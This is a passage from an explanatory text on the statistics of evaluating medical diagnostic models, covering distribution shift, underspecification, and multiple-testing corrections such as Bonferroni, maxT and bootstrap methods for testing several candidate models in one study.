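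Distribution shift can mean that the new patients are harder to classify, or that the model relied on something peculiar to the old ones. To tell which, researchers can develop a new model at the new hospital by the same procedure and test it on patients there who were not used to develop it. If it also reaches only 0.80, and had about as much training data, the new patients are probably harder to classify or their diagnoses less reliable. If it reaches 0.86, the original model probably depended on something that did not hold at the new hospital.

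DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) made a comparison of this kind with models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They trained models on each of two collections of images and tested them on held-out images from both. The models did very well on held-out images from their own collection and much worse on those from the other, whichever collection they had trained on. Neither ordinary overfitting nor the difficulty of one collection could therefore explain the drop. DeGrave and colleagues then examined which parts of the images had influenced the predictions, and found that the models relied partly on features outside the lungs, such as the text markers that radiographers place at the edge of an X-ray.

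## What can be lost by discarding candidates before the study

Under the single-model rule, developers discard all but one of their candidates before they have any results from the study's patients. Discarding a poor model does no harm, but developers sometimes discard their best one, and they cannot go back to it afterwards without invalidating the statistics. The expected loss depends on how often they choose the wrong model and how much worse it is than the best one.

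### Choosing between two models

Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 0.85 and model B 0.82. The developers don't know this, so they run both on 100 validation patients and keep the one with the higher score. Patients whom both models classify correctly, or both incorrectly, don't affect the choice. If exactly one model is right on 12% of patients, A alone must be right on 7.5% of all patients and B alone on 4.5%, because A is three percentage points more accurate.

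To find how often B wins by luck, give each patient a value of +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is A's lead over B. Its expected value is 0.075 − 0.045 = 0.03. Its standard error, known as a paired standard error because both models analyse the same patients, is

√((0.12 − 0.03²) / n).

For 100 patients this is 0.0345, so A's true lead is only 0.87 standard errors, and B scores higher about 19% of the time. With 400 patients the standard error halves, the lead becomes 1.74 standard errors, and B scores higher about 4% of the time. (These figures include half of the ties. With 100 patients, B is strictly ahead about 15% of the time and the two tie about 8% of the time.)

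The covariance formula that Westphal and Brannath use gives the same standard error. It starts from the share of patients both models classify correctly, here 77.5%. Using the same patients for both models helps the developers considerably. If they tested each model on a separate group of 100 patients, the standard error would be 0.052 and B would win 28% of the time.

A difference of three percentage points in accuracy can decide whether the evaluation study succeeds. If the minimum accuracy is 0.80 and the study has 400 patients, a model passes the Wald test at the 2.5% level when it classifies at least 335 of them correctly. Model A has a 78% chance of doing so and model B has a 20% chance. Developers who chose between them using 100 validation patients would succeed about 67% of the time, and those who used 400 would succeed about 76% of the time.

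### More candidates and near-ties

The more models A is compared with, the more likely it is that one of them beats it by luck. Suppose A is compared with nine models like B, and in every pair, one model is right and the other wrong on 12% of patients. One of the nine then scores highest about 59% of the time with 100 validation patients, and about 20% of the time with 400.

But if the winning rival is nearly as good as A, the developers lose little. The table shows this for two models where exactly one is correct for 12% of patients. The average loss is the chance of choosing the worse model multiplied by the true gap between them, in percentage points.

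| True gap | Worse model chosen, 100 patients | Average loss, 100 patients | Worse model chosen, 400 patients | Average loss, 400 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.22 | 39% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.39 | 28% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 19% | 0.58 | 4% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 4% | 0.24 | under 0.1% | under 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | under 0.1% | under 0.01 |

Developers most often choose the wrong candidate when the gap between candidates is half a point, but then the mistake hardly matters. With 100 patients, the average loss is greatest when the gap is two or three points, which is large enough to make a study fail but too small to detect reliably.

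Developers can get more validation data by moving records out of the training set. *Small Data, Big Decisions* (Bornschein, Visin and Osindero, 2020) found that training neural networks on smaller subsets of the data can make the choice between networks more reliable. However, the model that performs best when trained on few records may not be the best when trained on many.

### Fetal heart recordings

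These calculations assume that the validation patients resemble those in the study. Westphal and Brannath describe an example in which they probably did not. It uses 2,126 cardiotocograms, recordings of a fetus's heart rate and the mother's contractions. Three obstetricians had agreed on a label for each recording. They classed 1,655 as normal and 471 as suspect or pathological. The models had to tell these two groups apart using 24 features, including measures of the fetal heart rate.

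Westphal and Brannath used the earliest 1,594 recordings for learning and the last 532 for evaluation, to imitate the delay between development and a later study. They trained 100 candidate logistic regressions with different penalties on the coefficients. The best had a cross-validated accuracy of 93.5%, and seven others came within one standard error of it. They evaluated all eight against a required accuracy of 80%.

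On the later recordings, the eight models' accuracies ranged from 72.9% to 79.5%, and the model that did best in validation had the lowest. Under the single-model rule, Westphal and Brannath would have tested only that model and reported 72.9%, with a lower confidence limit of 69.7%. The most accurate model classified 35 more recordings correctly than that one. Its accuracy was 78.7% after a correction for picking the highest score (explained in the next section), and its lower confidence limit was 75.9%.

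Neither model could be shown to exceed 80%, so the study would have failed with either one. Chance may also explain part of the gap between them. If eight equally good models had errors with a correlation of 0.75, their highest and lowest accuracies over 532 recordings would differ by about 2.6 points on average. Overall accuracy is also a weak measure here, because calling every recording normal would be correct for about 78% of the full data set.

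One data set cannot show that testing several models generally helps. In Westphal and Brannath's other example, on breast cancer, three models classified 137, 137 and 136 of 142 samples correctly. The model that did best in validation was one of the two with 137, so testing it alone would have lost nothing. Estimating the average gain takes simulations, which a later section covers.

### Models that tie in development and differ elsewhere

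The fall from 93.5% to below 80% is too large to be due to chance, and Westphal and Brannath suspect a systematic difference between the earlier and later recordings. Such a distribution shift can change the models' ranking as well as lower their scores.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may have learned different rules, and the differences may appear only when the models are tested on other kinds of data.

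In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy. The models differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The researchers then tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. The models' AUCs varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set. Scores vary more in small samples, and this set had only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference remained significant after allowing for sample size (p = 0.007).

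Ten models for skin conditions likewise differed more within some skin types than overall. The variation was hard to explain by chance for only one skin type (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call this result exploratory.

The effect was much larger in a harsher test with everyday photographs. Fifty models, again identical except for their random starting values, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

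More validation patients from the same hospital would not solve this problem. Suppose ten models are equally accurate at the hospital that supplied the development data, but their accuracies at a new hospital vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best of the ten will be about three points more accurate there than one picked at random. The developers cannot identify that model by adding patients from the old hospital, because all ten are equally accurate on those patients.

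Keeping several candidates helps only if they fail in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a misleading cue, such as the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious skin lesions, improves accuracy on the development data. A model must use the cue to score as well as possible on such data, so the top candidates would tend to fail together where the marks are missing.

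### Eight retinopathy systems on the same patients

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) compared eight commercial systems on photographs from 201,438 visits to a screening programme in north-east London. No company had used these photographs to develop its system or had access to the human graders' verdicts, which served as the reference standard.

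The systems' sensitivities for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. They also gave positive results in 13.5% to 69.5% of visits without such disease.

Different cut-offs may explain part of this variation, but not all. Two of the systems, DRISTi and Remidio, had nearly the same sensitivity, 87.2% and 87.0%, but false-positive rates of 44.0% and 19.1%. Over the 171,337 visits without referable disease, DRISTi would have produced about 43,000 more false positives than Remidio. A study of DRISTi alone would have measured its false-positive rate correctly, but could not have shown that another system did much better on the same patients.

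These were finished products from different companies, so they may differ more than one developer's candidates would. The study shows how much the performance of systems can differ on new patients, but not how often a developer discards the better of two models.

The best choice of system can also depend on where it is used. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) reports a comparison of four systems on 689 people in Tanzania, of whom 379 had referable disease. Three of the four had also been tested in the London study. The sensitivities below include photographs that human graders could not grade, but the London figures above exclude them.

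| System | Sensitivity, London | Specificity, London | Sensitivity, Tanzania | Specificity, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 74.5% | 83.9% | 79.0% |
| Remidio | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.7% | 70.3% |
| MONA | 75.2% | 86.5% | 89.5% | 76.8% |

OphtAI was the most sensitive of the three systems in London and the least sensitive in Tanzania. The software versions and cut-offs may have differed between the studies, and the Tanzanian study was too small to identify a single best system. Even so, a Tanzanian health service that chose the most sensitive system from the London results would have chosen the one that missed the most disease among its own patients.

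### Choosing the cut-off too early

Each cut-off counts as a candidate, so developers who lock one before the study also discard the rest. The choice of cut-off is unreliable when there are few patients. *Data driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimate* (2021) drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people from a database of 13,255, assembled to study a questionnaire for postnatal depression, and found the cut-off in each sample that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. This cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 points. With samples of 200, it still ranged from 6 to 16.

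Many real studies are about this small. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* cites a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, in which the median study had 194 participants, about 20 of whom had depression.

A cut-off can also suit the development patients but not those in the study. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed in both diseased and healthy people, with means of 2 and 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A cut-off of 1 then gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 84%. If the study's camera takes darker photographs, which lower every score by 0.5, the sensitivity falls to 69% and the specificity rises to 93%.

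The model still separates the two groups just as well as before, and lowering the cut-off to 0.5 would restore both figures to 84%. But if the required sensitivity is 75%, the locked version is inadequate and will probably fail. A shift in scores could also explain why Remidio and MONA were 13 to 14 points more sensitive but about 10 points less specific in Tanzania than in London. There are other possible explanations, such as a different mix of patients.

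Investigators can guard against this by testing several cut-offs in the study. Westphal and Zapf give an example with 25 candidates, some of which were the same risk model with different cut-offs. Only four passed, and all used the lowest cut-off. If a team had chosen a higher cut-off beforehand, its study might well have failed even though the model was good.

### Repeating a failed study with the runner-up

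Defenders of the single-model rule can reply that developers are free to test the runner-up in a second study if their first choice fails. Developers who chose between models A and B using 100 validation patients have a 67% chance of success in a first study of 400 patients. Testing the other model on 400 new patients after a failure raises their chance of at least one success to 82%.

A third of the time, however, they have to recruit those 400 extra patients and put each one through the reference standard. Repeating the IDx-DR trial would have meant finding about 900 more people, whereas running a second model on the photographs from the first trial would have cost very little. But if investigators decide to do this only after seeing the first model fail, they are using the test data to choose a model.

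A second study also takes time. Recruitment for the IDx-DR trial lasted about six months, and the FDA authorised the system nine months after recruitment ended. If the trial had failed, the company would have needed time to plan and fund another before recruiting again. Meanwhile, patients would have gone without a test that might have been good enough.

With more than two candidates, the developers may not know which to try next if the first one fails. If Westphal and Brannath had tested only their validation winner on the later heart recordings, they would have learned that it failed, but not which of the other seven was best. They would still have had only the validation ranking, in which the worst of the eight came first. Testing the others one at a time could have taken up to seven more studies, each with 532 new recordings, and judging by the original evaluation, most or all of them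 would have failed.

Repeated attempts also raise the risk of a false claim, as testing several models in one study does. If each study carries a 2.5% risk, the total can reach 4.9% over two studies and 12% over five. Recruiting new patients each time does not prevent this, because every study is another chance to pass by luck. Testing all the models on the same patients would usually make the total risk a little lower, because the models' errors would be correlated.

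If each model is treated as a separate product and allowed its own 2.5% chance of passing by mistake, a company that keeps testing inadequate models will eventually have one to sell, because it will sell whichever model passes first. This is so even though the runner-up, considered alone, still has at most a 2.5% chance of passing by mistake.

Developers who want to keep the total risk at 2.5% can plan for two studies and test one model in each at 1.25%. Each study then needs about 21% more patients for the same power. They have to decide this before the first study, because testing the first model at the full 2.5% leaves no allowance for the second.

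## Testing several fixed models in one study

Developers can avoid both choosing a model early and recruiting a second group of patients by testing several fixed models in one study. They run every model on every patient, compare each model's accuracy with the same minimum, and then choose among those that pass. However, each model has to beat the minimum by a wider margin than if it were tested alone, and the chosen model's score needs a correction because picking the best of several scores tends to overstate accuracy.

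### The hypotheses and the test statistic

Suppose that m models enter the study. Model j has a true sensitivity Se(j) and a true specificity Sp(j), and the minimums are Se₀ and Sp₀. The null hypothesis for model j, which the investigators have to reject before they can claim anything for it, is

H(j): Se(j) ≤ Se₀ or Sp(j) ≤ Sp₀.

The "or" means each model still has to beat both minimums. The study succeeds if the investigators reject H(j) for at least one model. If doctors already use another test for the disease, its sensitivity and specificity on the same patients can replace the fixed minimums.

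Westphal and Zapf calculate the ordinary Wald statistic for each measure and keep the smaller of the two:

Z(j) = min[ (estimated sensitivity − Se₀) / its standard error, (estimated specificity − Sp₀) / its standard error ].

Model j passes if Z(j) exceeds a critical value c, which is the same for all models. Checking the smaller statistic is enough, because if it exceeds c, the other does too.

### Three ways to set the critical value

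With no correction, c is 1.96 for a one-sided risk of 2.5%, regardless of the number of models. This limits the risk of a false claim for each model but not the family-wise error rate, which is the risk of at least one false claim in the study.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of models. With ten models, each is allowed a 0.25% risk, and c rises to 2.81. The correction is valid regardless of how the models' errors are related. Dividing by ten is enough, even though ten models involve twenty comparisons, because each model has to pass on both measures.

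A higher critical value, c, requires a larger study. For 80% power, the number of patients needed is roughly proportional to (c + 0.84)², which is 7.8 when c is 1.96 and 13.3 when c is 2.81. Correcting for ten models therefore requires about 70% more patients if only one of them is good enough. If several are, the increase is smaller because each has its own chance of passing.

The maxT method reduces this drawback by accounting for the correlation between the models' errors. Westphal and colleagues, who adapted it from work by Torsten Hothorn, Frank Bretz and Peter Westfall, estimate the correlations from the study's own results. They then set the critical value at the level that the highest of the m statistics would exceed by chance 2.5% of the time if the models only just equalled the minimum.

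Similar models need less correction because they get lucky on the same patients. Two models that gave the same verdict on every patient would pass or fail together, so testing both would add no risk at all. Suppose instead that two models each detect 90% of diseased patients and that both detect the same 87.75%. The correlation between their errors is then

(0.8775 − 0.90 × 0.90) / (0.90 × 0.10) = 0.75.

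The table shows the effect for ten models when every pair has the same correlation and only one model is good enough.

| Correlation between errors | Critical value | Extra patients for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, any correlation | 2.81 | 70% |
| 0 | 2.80 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 61% |
| 0.75 | 2.57 | 48% |
| 0.9 | 2.38 | 32% |
| 1 | 1.96 | 0% |

MaxT lowers the critical value only slightly from Bonferroni's unless the models are very similar. In the earlier tuberculosis example, the runner-up of five models had a Z of 2.36, which fell short of the Bonferroni critical value of 2.58. With maxT, the critical value would be 2.41 at a correlation of 0.75, so the runner-up would still fail. But it would pass at a correlation of 0.9, where the critical value would be 2.27.

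Having two measures limits the saving further. Sensitivity is estimated in people with the disease and specificity in people without it, so their chance errors are independent. For each model, maxT uses the measure whose estimate is closer to its minimum, or further below it, so it treats a model limited by sensitivity as independent of one limited by specificity. This matters even when the candidates have the same model weights, and so identical scores, but different cut-offs, because high cut-offs risk failing on sensitivity and low ones on specificity.

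The shares of risk don't have to be equal. Westphal and colleagues suggest giving more to the models that looked most promising in development, although they have not worked out the best division. If the leading candidate of ten received 2% and the other nine split the remaining 0.5% equally, the critical value would be 2.05 for the leader and 3.26 for each of the others. Confirming the leader would then take only about 7% more patients than testing it alone.

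### Confidence regions and comparison regions

The same critical value gives a lower bound for every model:

lower bound = estimate − c × standard error.

The heart-recording study described earlier shows how much the correlation can help. Westphal and Brannath's lower bound for the best of their eight models, at the 5% level, was 3.6 percentage points below that model's score. The standard error was 1.75 points, so the maxT critical value must have been about 2.1. It would have been 1.645 for a single model and 2.50 with a Bonferroni correction for eight.

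When a study measures both sensitivity and specificity, investigators can draw two kinds of region around each model's result. Confidence regions cover the true sensitivity and specificity of every model at once, with a probability of, for example, 97.5%. All 2m bounds must be correct, so the Bonferroni correction divides the risk by 2m. A comparison region is used only to decide whether a model beats both minimums. For the reason given above, the correction then divides the risk only by m, which makes the region smaller. A model passes if its whole comparison region lies above both minimums.

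The lower limit of 85.8% for the best tuberculosis model's sensitivity comes from its comparison region. The confidence region uses a critical value of 2.81 instead of 2.58, which lowers the limit to 85.3%. Both limits are above the required 85%, but in a smaller study the choice of region can determine whether a model passes. Westphal and Zapf give an example with four tests, 30 diseased people and 90 healthy people, where one test passes if judged by the comparison regions but none pass if judged by the confidence regions.

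Investigators who judge success by confidence regions therefore lose power for no benefit. But those who want to quote lower limits for sensitivity and specificity as findings in their own right need confidence regions, because comparison regions limit only the risk that both lower limits are too high for at least one model.

### Correcting the winner's score

Westphal and Brannath correct the winner's inflated score by calculating the lower bound at a 50% risk instead of 2.5% or 5%:

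corrected estimate = raw estimate − c(50%) × standard error,

where the highest of the m statistics has an even chance of exceeding c(50%) when all the models equal the minimum. By construction, the probability that any model's corrected estimate is above its true accuracy is at most 50%. The winner is one of these models, so the probability that its own corrected estimate is too high is also at most 50%. Statisticians call such an estimate median-conservative. If all the models are equally accurate, the probability is exactly 50%, apart from the approximations involved.

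For the heart recordings, the correction was 0.8 percentage points, but it would have been about 2.4 with eight independent models. In the tuberculosis example, the winner's sensitivity of 91% would be corrected to 89.8% if the five models' errors had a correlation of 0.75, and to 88.7% if the errors were independent.

In Westphal and Brannath's simulations, the correction removed the upward bias when they tested a moderate number of promising models. When they tested all 100 candidates, the corrected score was too low on average, because the correction treats every model as a possible winner and many had no real chance. The guarantee is also weaker when sensitivity and specificity are estimated together. Westphal and colleagues show only that, for any model, both corrected values will be too high at most half of the time, so either one may be too high more often than that.

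### The pairs bootstrap

Bonferroni and maxT both assume that the estimates follow a normal curve, which is a poor approximation when few patients have the disease. The pairs bootstrap instead finds the critical value by resampling the study's patients. Each patient is one row, containing the true diagnosis and the predictions of all m models. The bootstrap draws n rows at random with replacement from the n in the study, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. Keeping each row whole preserves the correlation between the models' predictions.

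The computer then recalculates the estimates and standard errors, finds Z(j) for every model and records the highest. It repeats the whole process thousands of times to show how high the best statistic gets by luck, so the calculation has to represent models that do not truly beat both minimums. The critical value is the level that 2.5% of the recorded maximums exceed. The investigators compare each model's original Z(j) with this value.

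Westphal and Zapf also tried a "wild" bootstrap, which resamples the deviations from each model's average and multiplies them by random numbers. It performed about as well, but it is more complicated and was not designed for yes-or-no data. The fifth method they compared, besides the two bootstraps, Bonferroni and maxT, was Bayesian.

### How often false claims occur

Westphal and Zapf first simulated the worst case, in which every model exactly equals the minimum on one measure and is perfect on the other. Such a model never fails on the second measure, so a lucky result on the first is enough to produce a false claim. They used ten models, a minimum of 0.80 for both measures, three healthy people for every diseased one, and a target of 2.5%.

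Without correction, at least 20% of the studies made a false claim. Bonferroni and maxT also had high error rates, 10% to 14%, with 100 participants, of whom only 25 were diseased. With 800 participants the rate was still about 5%. Raising the minimum sensitivity to 0.90 increased the error rate at 100 participants to 22%. The two bootstraps and the Bayesian method met the target error rate at every sample size except the smallest, where they still came much closer to it than Bonferroni and maxT did.

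The Bonferroni correction can fail if the test on each model is inaccurate. Suppose that a model with a true sensitivity of 0.80 detects 24 of 25 diseased patients. Its estimated standard error is small because the estimated sensitivity is close to 1, so the Wald statistic is 4.1, far above the critical value of 2.81. But an exact calculation shows that such a model will detect 24 or more about 2.7% of the time, eleven times the 0.25% intended for each model after the correction divides the risk by ten.

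If a model detects all 25 patients, its estimated standard error is zero and Z is undefined. Westphal and colleagues therefore add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error, which turns 25 out of 25 into 26 out of 27. This pulls every estimate slightly towards 50%.

They ran their own worst-case simulations for maxT, with 20% of participants diseased. The highest error rate was close to 14%, for 20 models, a minimum of 0.90 and 200 participants. It did not fall to the 2.5% target until the study had 20,000 participants. A small departure from the worst case greatly reduced the number needed. When each successive model was just 0.1 percentage points less accurate than the one before, maxT met the target with about 1,800 participants. With a minimum of 0.80, about 400 were enough.

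In Westphal and Zapf's more realistic simulations, the models were risk scores with various cut-offs, so raising sensitivity lowered specificity. The error rate was below 0.5% for all the methods at nearly every sample size. Real candidates are rarely perfect on one measure and exactly at the minimum on the other, and it is even less likely that all of them are at once.

This makes the worst-case figures less alarming, but investigators can't know in advance that their models are far from the worst case, and regulators usually want a guarantee that holds in every case. Westphal and Zapf recommend the pairs bootstrap, and consider maxT a good, simpler alternative for larger samples. Whether a sample counts as large depends on the size of its smaller group, usually the diseased patients.

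### Twenty-five candidates for diagnosing breast cancer

Westphal and Zapf applied the pairs bootstrap to 569 breast masses, of which 212 were cancers. Doctors had sampled each mass with a fine needle, and software had computed 30 features of the cell nuclei from digitised images. The minimum was higher for sensitivity (90%) than for specificity (70%) because missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm.

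The investigators trained five logistic regressions on 379 of the masses. The regressions differed in how the fitting procedure penalised large coefficients, and some penalties remove features from the model. Each regression gives a probability of cancer, and the investigators fixed five cut-offs, from 10% to 50%. Pairing each regression with each cut-off gave 25 candidates, which they tested on the remaining 190 masses, 71 of them cancers.

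Four candidates passed, all with the 10% cut-off. Their estimated sensitivities ranged from 97.9% to 99.3% and their specificities from 85.4% to 88.8%. These estimates are adjusted slightly towards 50%, and they correspond to detecting 70 or all 71 of the cancers and correctly identifying 102 to 106 of the 119 benign masses.

The investigators could then choose among the four models for any reason, because the correction covers all 25 claims together. The sparsest model used 11 features, and the others used 18, 19 and 23. The investigators suggest the sparsest as a sensible choice because a model with fewer features is easier to interpret. Others might prefer the model with the highest Z, the best average of sensitivity and specificity, or the most reliable probabilities.

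The evidence is weaker for any of the four that missed a cancer. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would detect at least 70 of 71 cancers about 0.5% of the time. An exact test with a Bonferroni correction for 25 candidates would require this probability to be at most 0.2%, even with an overall risk of 5%, so a model that missed one cancer would fail. That test is stricter than necessary here, since candidates that share a regression or a cut-off make many of the same errors. But the result can depend on the method of correction, so investigators should name the method in their analysis plan.

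In a second analysis of the same data, Westphal and Zapf tested three single measurements, each with five cut-offs, on all 569 masses. Only one of the 15 candidates could be shown to beat both the minimum sensitivity and the minimum specificity. This rule classified a mass as cancerous if its largest nucleus had an area above 700 square micrometres. Its sensitivity was 96.0% and its specificity 80.6%, with lower comparison limits of 92.1% and 74.6%. Some of the other candidates had a higher sensitivity or a higher specificity than this rule.

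### Bootstrap tilting

*Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (Rink and Brannath, 2023) constructs confidence bounds directly, whereas the methods described so far derive them from a test. It extends bootstrap tilting, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1981 for a single estimate.

Suppose that one model classifies 90 of 100 patients correctly. Giving more weight to the ten patients it got wrong describes an imaginary population in which the model is less accurate. The analyst increases these weights until a score of 90 or more would occur only 5% of the time. This happens when the weighted accuracy is about 84%, which becomes the lower bound. For several models, Rink and Brannath's multiplicity-adjusted version works as follows:

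1. Run all the locked models on the evaluation patients and pick the one with the best score.
2. Draw thousands of resamples of these patients and calculate every model's score in each.
3. Replace each score by its rank among the same model's resampled scores, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. This puts all the models on a common scale.
4. Record the highest rank in each resample. Let F(u) be the share of resamples in which this highest rank is no more than u.
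5. Choose trial weights for the patients and estimate q, the probability under those weights that the winner would score no higher than it really did. Reweighting the existing resamples gives q without drawing new ones.
6. Adjust the weights until F(q) = 0.95. The winner's weighted score is its lower bound.

With one model, F(q) equals q, so the method reduces to ordinary tilting. With six independent models, q would have to be about 0.991, which requires more tilting and lowers the bound. Similar models tend to reach their highest ranks in the same resamples, so they require less tilting than independent ones.

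The method requires no retraining and works for accuracy, the AUC and any other measure that can weight patients unequally. It fails when the selected model makes no errors, because there are then no errors to give more weight to. Rink and Brannath suggest using an exact binomial bound in that case.

They tested the method in simulations with 5,000 runs for each setting. In each run they trained 100 penalised logistic regressions and kept a quarter of the data for evaluation: 50 or 100 cases for measuring accuracy, and 100 or 150 for the AUC. Across all settings, their bounds were the most reliable of the seven types they compared. In most settings, the bound was below the winner's true performance at least 95% of the time, as intended.

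For accuracy, the corrected lower bounds were higher than those from the best competing methods, even though the competitors tested only one model and needed no correction. For the AUC, they were about the same as those from ordinary tilting on one model. DeLong's method, a standard one for the AUC, gave higher bounds, but these exceeded the true value too often. The models chosen during evaluation were also slightly better than those picked beforehand, mainly in the smaller samples.

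Rink and Brannath also applied the method to another breast-cancer data set, with 175 cases for evaluation. The best model had an accuracy of 96.0%. Testing it alone gave a lower bound of 92.9% by ordinary tilting. Testing six models gave 92.8% by the new method, but 91.3% by ordinary tilting with a correction that ignored the correlation between the models. All six were penalised regressions of the same kind, which made their errors unusually similar. The new method's advantage would be smaller with more varied models.

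Rink (2025), in *Confidence Limits for Prediction Performance*, proved that the bounds reach the intended reliability as the sample grows, and reported reliable results for both regressions and random forests, which combine many decision trees. An independent comparison by Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024), *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML*, was less favourable. In simulated data sets of 500 cases, the bound for the AUC was below the true value 93% to 98% of the time when the two classes were equally common, but only 81% to 85% of the time when the smaller class made up 10% of cases.

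On real data sets cut down to 50 cases, the bound was below the true value 94% of the time in one data set, 52% in another and 19% in a third. On six data sets with 500 cases, it was below the true value between 91% and 100% of the time.

Paraschakis and colleagues found that their own methods, which use cross-validation instead of separate evaluation data, did best. Three of the four researchers work for a company that sells software for building models automatically. Rink found that one of these methods does not always track the accuracy of the particular model that doctors would use, so each side has simulations that favour its own approach. But Paraschakis and colleagues' results for small and unbalanced samples are a good reason not to rely on tilting when a study has only a few diseased patients. Rink and Brannath's simulations used balanced samples and did not cover that situation.

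### What testing several models still requires

Even with these corrections, developers cannot change a model during the study. Westphal and colleagues stress that naming a learning algorithm and its settings in the protocol is not enough to identify the model. Neural networks start from random weights, so training twice with the same settings produces two different models, and only the exact weights specify which one is in the study.

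Investigators who test several models also give up the unbiased estimate that comes from testing one. They can report the best-scoring model's raw score, which is too high on average, or its corrected score, which may be too low. The bias matters little to a regulator who only needs to know whether the model exceeds the minimum, but it matters more to a hospital that wants to predict how many cases the model will miss. The most useful report would give both scores and the number of models tested.

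Testing extra models can require many more readers when the software only assists a doctor, because the study then has to measure the doctor's decisions with each model's help. A radiologist who has read a scan with one model's help may remember it when reading it again with another's. Westphal and colleagues note that, in the worst case, each model needs its own independent readers. If three radiologists read every scan with each model, a study of ten models would then need thirty radiologists. The supply of readers may therefore limit the number of models well before statistical constraints do.

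## How many candidates to take forward, and what is gained

If developers test too few models in a study, they may leave out the best one because it ranked low in validation. If they test too many, each model has to beat the minimum required performance by a wider margin, and mediocre models have more chances to get the top score by luck.

Suppose a study is large enough to give a good model, tested alone, an 80% chance of passing at the 2.5% level. If the developers add nine models that are not good enough, and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the maxT critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.57 and the good model's chance of passing falls to 59%. If all ten models are as good as the first, the chance that at least one passes is 86%. Extra candidates help only if they have a realistic chance of passing.

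Adding weak candidates can reduce the lower bound for the best model. In Rink and Brannath's breast-cancer example, testing six models instead of one hardly changed this bound, but testing twelve reduced it from 92.8% to 92.0%, although the best score was the same.

### Four selection rules

Under the single-model rule, developers test only the model that performed best in validation. At the other extreme, they can test every candidate they trained and choose among them using only the study's results.

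The one-standard-error rule is a compromise. Developers subtract one standard error from the best validation score and test every model that scored at least that much. If the best model classified 90% of 100 validation patients correctly, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so every model with 87% or more enters the study. With 400 validation patients, the limit would be 88.5%, so fewer models would usually qualify. This rule selected eight of the 100 models in the heart-recording example. When sensitivity and specificity both matter, Westphal and colleagues apply the rule to balanced accuracy, the average of the two. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that subtracting one standard error works better than subtracting, say, 0.5 or 2 standard errors.

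They also propose a Bayesian rule, which picks the number of models that maximises the expected performance of the one finally chosen. They measure a model's performance by its true sensitivity or its true specificity, whichever is smaller. Then

expected final performance = sum over the models in the study of (true performance × probability of being chosen).

Suppose model A came first in validation and has a true performance of 0.80, while model B came second and has a true performance of 0.84. Testing A alone gives a final performance of 0.80. If the study tests both and B wins 90% of the time, the expected final performance is 0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.836. Now add eight models with a true performance of 0.78. If B then wins 78% of the time, A wins 8%, and one of the eight wins 14%, the expected final performance falls to 0.828.

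### The Bayesian rule step by step

In practice, developers don't know the true performances, so they have to simulate the study before running it:

1. Rank the candidates by the smaller of their two Wald statistics, calculated from the validation data.
2. Use the validation results to work out which true sensitivities and specificities are plausible for each model, and how often pairs of models are right about the same patients. The starting assumption is that all values are equally likely.
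3. Draw one plausible set of true values at random.
4. Simulate a study of the planned size in which the models have these true values.
5. Find which model would win if only the first-ranked model had entered, then if the first two had, then the first three, and so on. Each time, record the winner's true performance, not its score.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 hundreds of times and average the results for each number of models.

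Westphal and colleagues illustrate the rule with one simulated data set of 100 validation patients. For a planned study of 200 patients, the expected final performance was highest with 30 models, at 82.51%, compared with 82.49% with 15 models. This difference is too small to distinguish from the simulation error of 0.17 percentage points. They therefore recommend the smallest number of models whose expected performance is within one simulation error of the maximum, which here is 15. Under a Bonferroni correction, if only one model were good enough, testing 30 models instead of 15 would require about 11% more patients for the same power.

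The calculation uses the planned size of the study, so developers can include more models when they expect more patients, whereas the one-standard-error rule depends only on the validation results. Developers can also change the assumed prevalence if it will be different among the study's patients. However, the simulation treats each model's true performance as close to its validation score, and selection inflates the top scores. The forecast of 82.5% is therefore probably too high, although it may still be a reasonable guide to how many models to test.

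### Simulations of overall accuracy

Westphal and Brannath (2020) simulated the whole process from training to the final claim. In each of 5,000 runs per scenario, they generated 200 or 400 development patients with 50 measurements each, trained 100 penalised logistic regressions and ranked them by ten-fold cross-validation. They then tested the selected models on 100 to 800 new patients. They used another 100,000 simulated patients to measure each model's true accuracy.

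The one-standard-error rule selected a median of eight models. Compared with testing only the model that performed best in validation, it raised the chance of a successful study by up to 10 percentage points. Testing all 100 models often gave a lower chance of success than testing one. In the smallest studies, the rate of false claims reached as much as 10%, above the 5% target, but Westphal and Brannath checked that false claims did not account for the additional successes.

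The final model's accuracy improved only slightly because all the rules produced models that were, on average, nearly as accurate as the best of the 100.

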